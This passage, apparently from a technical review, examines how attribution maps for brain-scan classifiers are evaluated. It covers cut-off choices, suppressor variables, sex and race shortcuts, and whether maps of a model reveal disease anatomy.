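Retraining therefore measures how much information about the diagnosis the highlighted parts contained. This is useful for choosing between methods over a whole dataset, but it can't show whether a map describes what one network did with one patient's scan.

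### Moving the cut-off

The choice of cut-off can reverse a ranking for the same maps, outlines and network. Suppose an image contains a tumour of 40 pixels. Map A's 20 highest-scoring pixels all lie inside the tumour, but it misses the other 20 tumour pixels. Map B spreads all 40 tumour pixels evenly among its top 100, so its top 20 contain eight of them. Map A therefore finds more of the tumour at a cut-off of 20 pixels, while map B finds more at a cut-off of 100.

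| Pixels highlighted | Dice score, map A | Dice score, map B |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Top 100 | 0.29 | 0.57 |

In Asare's results, the ranking of methods reverses when the measure changes. For the ViT-L/16 network, Grad-CAM++ put 10.0 per cent of its score inside the tumour and Grad-CAM put 6.0 per cent, measured on the same 165 images. When Asare instead took the top 20 per cent of each map and calculated its intersection over union with the tumour, Grad-CAM scored 0.025 and Grad-CAM++ scored 0.019. LIME and integrated gradients scored higher still, at 0.037 and 0.049, although they had put less of their score inside the tumour than either Grad-CAM method. Their figures come from fewer images, so that part of the reversal is less certain.

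The cut-off also limits how high a score can be. If a tumour fills 1.6 per cent of the image and the highlighted area fills 20 per cent, their intersection over union can't exceed about 0.08. Grad-CAM's score of 0.076 on EfficientNetV2-M, though low, is close to that maximum. It means that the highlighted fifth of the image contained nearly the whole tumour.

Measures that don't require a cut-off still depend on whether researchers remove weak scores first. If a map gives each of 10,000 tumour voxels a score of 1 and each of a million other voxels a score of 0.05, only 17 per cent of the total score lies inside the tumour. Setting all scores below 0.1 to zero raises this to 100 per cent. Reporting results at several cut-offs, as Siegel and colleagues did, shows whether the top-ranked method depends on the cut-off.

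### Results by study

Most tumour comparisons use two-dimensional slices in which an expert can outline the lesion. The exception is the main experiment of Jin and colleagues, which uses whole three-dimensional scans. Nobody can outline the widespread, gradual shrinkage of Alzheimer's disease, so a method's rank in this table may not hold for dementia or brain age.

| Study | Task | Methods | Yardstick | Winner |
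|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake and colleagues | Detecting glioma, 2D slices | Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP, RISE, ReX | Dice score with outline | ReX, then Grad-CAM |
| Jin and colleagues | Grading glioma, 3D scans | 16 methods | Share of score inside outline | DeepLIFT |
| Jin and colleagues | Grading glioma, 3D scans | 16 methods | Deletion | LIME |
| Jin and colleagues | Grading artificial tumours, 2D slices | 16 methods | Share of score inside the tumour the network used | Guided backpropagation |
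| Alelyani and colleagues | Type of tumour, 2D slices | Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP | Focus ratio | Grad-CAM |
| Alelyani and colleagues | Type of tumour, 2D slices | Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP | Deletion | LIME, by a small margin |
| Asare | Type of tumour, 2D slices | Grad-CAM, occlusion | Share of score inside outline | Grad-CAM on four networks, occlusion on two |
| Saranya and Suganya | Type of tumour, 2D slices | Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP | Judgement by eye | None |
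| Head-injury study cited by Sattar and colleagues | Mild head injury, 3D CT | Grad-CAM, occlusion | Sharpness | Occlusion |
| Thomas, Ré and Poldrack | Mental states, functional MRI | Mainly backward methods | Faithfulness | Methods that estimate contributions |
| Thomas, Ré and Poldrack | Mental states, functional MRI | Mainly backward methods | Agreement with statistical maps | Methods based on sensitivity |

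## A map of the model and a map of the disease

A map that passed every test so far would describe a network, but many researchers want to learn about a disease. Rahman and colleagues name both aims in their survey, checking models and extracting new knowledge about the brain. The step from one to the other usually goes unstated. Written out, the argument is:

1. The attribution method reports which parts of the scan drive the network's output.
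2. The network diagnoses the disease accurately.
3. An accurate network must rely on the effects of the disease.
4. Therefore the highlighted regions are the ones the disease affects.

The evidence on whether these methods identify what drives a model's output is mixed, as Grad-CAM's failures showed. Another reason for doubt is that Clark and colleagues found that watermarks in photographs received much less importance when bright pixels were encoded as small numbers instead of large ones, although the images contained the same information. Maps of T1-weighted and T2-weighted scans could differ for the same reason, because fluid is dark on T1 and bright on T2.

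High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a network has learned to detect the disease, because researchers usually measure accuracy against a doctor's diagnosis. Tinauer and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 71 to 87 per cent and a specificity of 44 to 71 per cent for clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. At that specificity, doctors diagnose Alzheimer's in 29 to 56 per cent of the people without it. A network that copied the doctors perfectly would copy these mistakes, and a correct map of it would partly show what makes a doctor suspect Alzheimer's.

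Reading a map of the model as a map of the disease assumes that an accurate network must rely on the disease, and this is the weakest step in the argument. The network can also use parts of the scan that carry no information about the disease, or cues that correlate with the diagnosis in only one dataset.

### Subtracting head size

Suppose a model uses two measurements, both expressed as deviations from the average. Measurement 1 is the disease signal plus head size, and measurement 2 is head size alone, which is unrelated to the disease. The model subtracts measurement 2 from measurement 1, which leaves the disease signal. Measurement 2 is called a suppressor variable because it carries no information about the disease by itself but helps the model cancel noise in another input.

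For a person with a disease signal of 1 and a head size of 2, the measurements are 3 and 2, and the output is 1. Setting measurement 2 to zero, its average, moves the output from 1 to 3, so its occlusion score is −2. The other methods also mark it:

| Method | Measurement 1 | Measurement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Input times gradient | 3 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients, average as baseline | 3 | −2 |
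| Occlusion with the average | 3 | −2 |
| LIME with equal weights | 3 | −2 |
| Interventional Shapley values | 3 | −2 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 1.25 | −0.25 |

The last row assumes that the signal and head size are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who knew only measurement 1 would attribute half of it to the disease and expect an output of 1.5. Adding measurement 2 then lowers the expected output to 1, a change of −0.5. Adding measurement 2 first changes nothing, so its average contribution is −0.25.

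A reader would take −2 as evidence against the disease. But a person with the same disease signal and a head size of −2 would get a score of +2 for the same measurement. In a group of patients who happened to have small heads, the measurement would look like a sign of disease on the average map.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) introduced this kind of example for recordings of brain activity, with a heartbeat in place of head size. In another example, one channel correlates with the correct answer at 0.83 and the other at 0.04, but the best linear classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight and reaches a correlation of 0.92. Looking only at the highest scores therefore doesn't solve the problem.

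In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived formulas for a similar two-measurement problem. The formulas show that the gradient, LIME, integrated gradients and both kinds of Shapley value give the suppressor a nonzero score when the noise in the two measurements is correlated. Using a benchmark on synthetic data, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many popular methods perform poorly for this reason.

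A deletion test wouldn't expose the problem either. If measurement 2 is set to zero for everyone, head size again adds error to the output and accuracy falls. Retraining doesn't help, because a model trained on measurement 1 alone could explain only half of the variation in the disease signal. Marking measurement 2 would therefore raise a map's score on both tests. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) concludes that faithfulness tests share the limitations of the methods they evaluate.

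The effect is smaller when the suppressor is a poor measure of the noise. If measurement 2 also contained random error as large as the variation in head size, the best linear model would give it half the weight of measurement 1 instead of an equal weight. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that real suppressors are unlikely to be perfectly unrelated to the target. These results come from linear models or simple synthetic data, so they show that suppressors can mislead a reader but not how much of a typical brain map suppressors account for.

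### Correct about the model

The map is right about the model, which does subtract measurement 2. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that an attribution can be faithful to either the model or the data, and that the choice depends on the attribution's purpose. For a linear model, the interventional Shapley value is the weight times the deviation from the average, which gives the 3 and −2 in the table. If the software failed to measure this person's head and entered the average, the output would rise to 3 and could cause a false alarm. The score of −2 gives the exact size of this change, which anyone maintaining the model needs to know.

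The two kinds of Shapley value differ on real data in the same way as in the earlier example of the hippocampus and amygdala. Chen and colleagues used health survey data from 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years without body mass index as an input. Interventional values gave body mass index a score of zero, while conditional values gave it some credit.

Haufe and colleagues question whether it makes sense to say that a model "uses" a suppressor. In the example, a larger head raises both measurements equally and the output stays the same. Setting only measurement 2 to zero describes an impossible person, whose head size affects one measurement but not the other. Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, that a method should give an input a nonzero score only if that input is statistically associated with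 the target.

This requirement suits a map of the disease better than a map of the model, but it can exclude inputs that are uninformative alone and necessary in combination. For example, a doctor can't judge whether a hippocampus is small without some idea of the size of the head. Two regions that indicate disease only when they differ from each other could both fail the requirement.

For linear models, the 2013 paper proposes a correction called the activation pattern, which replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the example, this gives 1 for measurement 1 and 0 for measurement 2. But it would also mark the amygdala for a model that uses only the hippocampus, because the two shrink together. The activation pattern removes the suppressor because it describes the data, so it no longer shows what the model uses. PatternLocal, the adjustment to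 LIME by Gjølbye and colleagues, extends the idea to nonlinear models.

### Sex, race and other shortcuts

A shortcut correlates with the diagnosis only because of how researchers collected or processed the scans. If one hospital scanned most of the patients and another most of the healthy people, a network can learn to recognise the scanner. The outline left by skull removal is another shortcut.

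A map can't separate a shortcut from a legitimate correction. Suppose most patients in the training data were women and most healthy people were men. Women have smaller heads on average, so the model could gain accuracy by subtracting 1.5 times measurement 2. The score for the same person would then be −3, of which −2 is the correction for head size and −1 is the shortcut, but the map would show only the total. The shortcut could be found without a map by checking the models' outputs among healthy people, where the good model's output doesn't depend on head size and the biased model's output falls by 0.5 for every unit.

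In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) tested for such shortcuts in Alzheimer's classifiers. They first showed that networks can recognise sex and race from skull-stripped scans. In the main Alzheimer's archive, the F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false positives, were 0.87 to 0.93 for sex. For race, they were 0.98 for White participants and 0.77 to 0.81 for Black participants, of whom there were only 85.

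They then built biased training sets in which one sex or race was over-represented among patients and the other among healthy people, and reversed the imbalance in the test set. Performance fell clearly for both sex-biased sets, and more for patients than for healthy people. It fell less for the race-biased sets, for which there were too few Black participants to create as strong an imbalance.

To locate the shortcut, Achara and colleagues ranked the atlas regions by their average Grad-CAM score:

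1. They ranked the regions for three networks: the biased Alzheimer's classifier, an ordinary one, and the classifier of sex or race.
2. They subtracted the ordinary classifier's ranks from the biased classifier's ranks, to find what the bias had changed.
3. They subtracted the same ordinary ranks from those of the sex or race classifier.
4. They correlated the two sets of differences.

| Biased training set | Correlation, ResNet50 | Correlation, SwinTransformer |
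|---|---|---|
| Sex, first set | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Sex, second set | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Race | 0.32 | 0.08 |

High correlations suggest that the biased classifier had moved towards the regions that reveal sex. But both differences contain the same ordinary ranks, so three unrelated rankings would give a correlation of about 0.5. Achara and colleagues allowed for this with a permutation test, which was significant for the first sex-biased set with both networks and for race with SwinTransformer, though the race correlation was only 0.08. Only the first sex-biased set therefore gives firm support, and that result depends on Grad-CAM, which did badly at finding known regions.

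The fall in performance on the reversed test set is better evidence, and it can be measured without a map. The researchers also report that they had trouble finding common patterns in the maps by eye. Unlike a watermark, which anyone can see, the signs of sex in a brain scan are spread over ordinary anatomy. The experiment shows that Alzheimer's classifiers can learn these shortcuts from strongly biased data, but not how many published classifiers have done so.

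### Atrophy shared across regions

A network that relies mainly on the disease can still produce a misleading map of it. Suppose atrophy spread evenly over 20 regions adds 10 points to the score, and a scanner artefact in one other region adds 2. If the contributions add up, every method that measures them assigns 0.5 to each atrophied region and 2 to the region with the artefact. The artefact ranks first, although atrophy adds five times as much to the score in total.

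When regions can replace each other, as in the example where any one of three is enough, occlusion may give none of them credit, while Shapley values divide the credit among them. If the hippocampus and amygdala carry nearly the same information, a network may learn to use only one, and a faithful map would give the other zero. A zero is therefore not evidence that the disease spares the region.

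Chen and colleagues found a related effect when they used models to search for biologically relevant inputs. Interventional Shapley values recovered more of the true inputs from a model that spreads its weight over correlated inputs than from a sparse model that uses only a few of them. For the sparse model, conditional Shapley values recovered more than interventional ones. The type of network and its training penalties therefore matter as much as the attribution method in a study of disease anatomy.

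### Agreement with published anatomy

Researchers often defend a map on the grounds that it highlights regions already linked to the disease. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2019) describes earlier Alzheimer's studies, several of them using occlusion, in which researchers judged the maps by visual impression. They mostly reported that the maps highlighted the hippocampus, amygdala and ventricles, and occasionally the thalamus or parietal lobe.

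Munroe and colleagues report that three studies using backward methods all identified the hippocampi and other temporal structures. Two of them list 344 people from the same archive, so their networks were probably trained on the same scans. These two are therefore probably not independent replications, since any peculiarity of that archive would appear in both.

Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, measured how well maps of the model agree with a map of the disease. They trained networks on scans of 250 patients and 252 healthy people and compared the networks' maps with a meta-analysis of 77 studies that reported 773 affected locations. The best network was 87 per cent accurate. The Dice overlap with the meta-analysis was 0.50 for LRP, 0.55 for integrated gradients and 0.54 for guided Grad-CAM.

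For a linear classifier, Wang and colleagues used activation patterns, the correction that removes suppressors, and the overlap was only 0.36. They take this as a sign that deep networks learn more meaningful features. But the comparison changed both the model and the mapping method, so the difference in overlap could also come from the method. The abstract gives no overlap for a map that doesn't depend on the network, such as the output of an edge detector, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.55 is due to the network.

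Measuring how much a heatmap overlaps with the regions known to be affected by a disease is as ambiguous as judging it by eye. The overlap can be high because the model relies on a shortcut in the same place as the disease. For example, skull removal leaves an outline along the cortex, which also shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. A low overlap could mean that the explanation method is bad, but also that the model uses a suppressor or has found an effect of the disease that was not known before. Using a target tied to one region, like those of Siegel and colleagues, at least rules out some of these explanations.

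### Faults and hypotheses

Maps remain useful for finding faults in a model, provided that somebody tests any fault they suggest. In *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (2022), the average maps of networks trained on scans that included the skull had their highest scores in the scalp and skull. This is a good reason to investigate, since Alzheimer's disease affects the brain, but it doesn't prove that the networks used a shortcut. The skull also shows head size, which a network could use to judge whether the brain has shrunk.

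Changing a suspected cue can show whether a network relies on it. Tinauer and colleagues removed the tissue contrast and retrained their networks, and Achara and colleagues reversed the imbalance between the sexes. If a network is already in use and can't be retrained, replacing the skull in the scan with that of a healthy person with a similar head size would show whether the diagnosis changes. Such checks are still needed when a map looks clean, because a cue spread thinly over the whole brain may not stand out.

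The other use is to suggest hypotheses about the disease, which researchers must then test in other data. Bloch and Friedrich's networks, for example, highlighted the optic chiasm. A follow-up study could use a different archive, with different scanners, to compare its volume in patients and in healthy people of the same age, sex and head size. Measurement 2 in the worked example would rightly fail this test. A shortcut would fail too, unless the new archive had the same flaw, so scans processed with the same skull-removal program wouldn't be an independent test.

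Maps are a poor guide to treatment, even when the highlighted region is diseased. Haufe and colleagues point out that treating a symptom may change a model's output without affecting the underlying condition. Editing a scan to replace a shrunken hippocampus with healthy tissue can change the model's diagnosis to "healthy", but the patient still has Alzheimer's disease.
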